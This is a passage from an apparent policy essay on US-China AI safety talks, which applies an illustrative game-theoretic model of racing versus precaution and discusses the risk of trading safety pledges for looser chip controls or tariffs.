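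In the illustrative model, a government takes precautions whatever its rival does only if its G is negative, meaning that it expects to lose by racing ahead. Few governments would want an AI system that their own operators could not control, so testing for that danger may meet this condition, but a limit on the size of training runs may not. Even the model's fearful government has a G of 1, so it races if it expects nothing in return and holds back only for a reward such as R = 3. Safety in parallel would leave that government racing unless the talks persuaded it that AI was more dangerous than it had thought.

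The dialogue could still make a later pledge more credible. Experts could agree on how to measure a training run, which would make a breach easier to define. Officials could also explain which of their own institutions can block a reversal. But talks can do little to make either public care about a breach or to give Chinese officials the means to punish Xi for one.

Sheehan also warns against using the dialogue to bargain, with China offering more safety in exchange for looser chip controls. He doubts that a half-hearted concession would make anyone safer, and thinks the United States should walk away if such a bargain is all China wants. The two governments have made bargaining harder to avoid by placing the dialogue inside their trade consultations, under the officials who lead those talks. If China promised safety tests there and soon received lower tariffs, Washington would struggle to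 tell whether Beijing feared AI or wanted to sell more goods.
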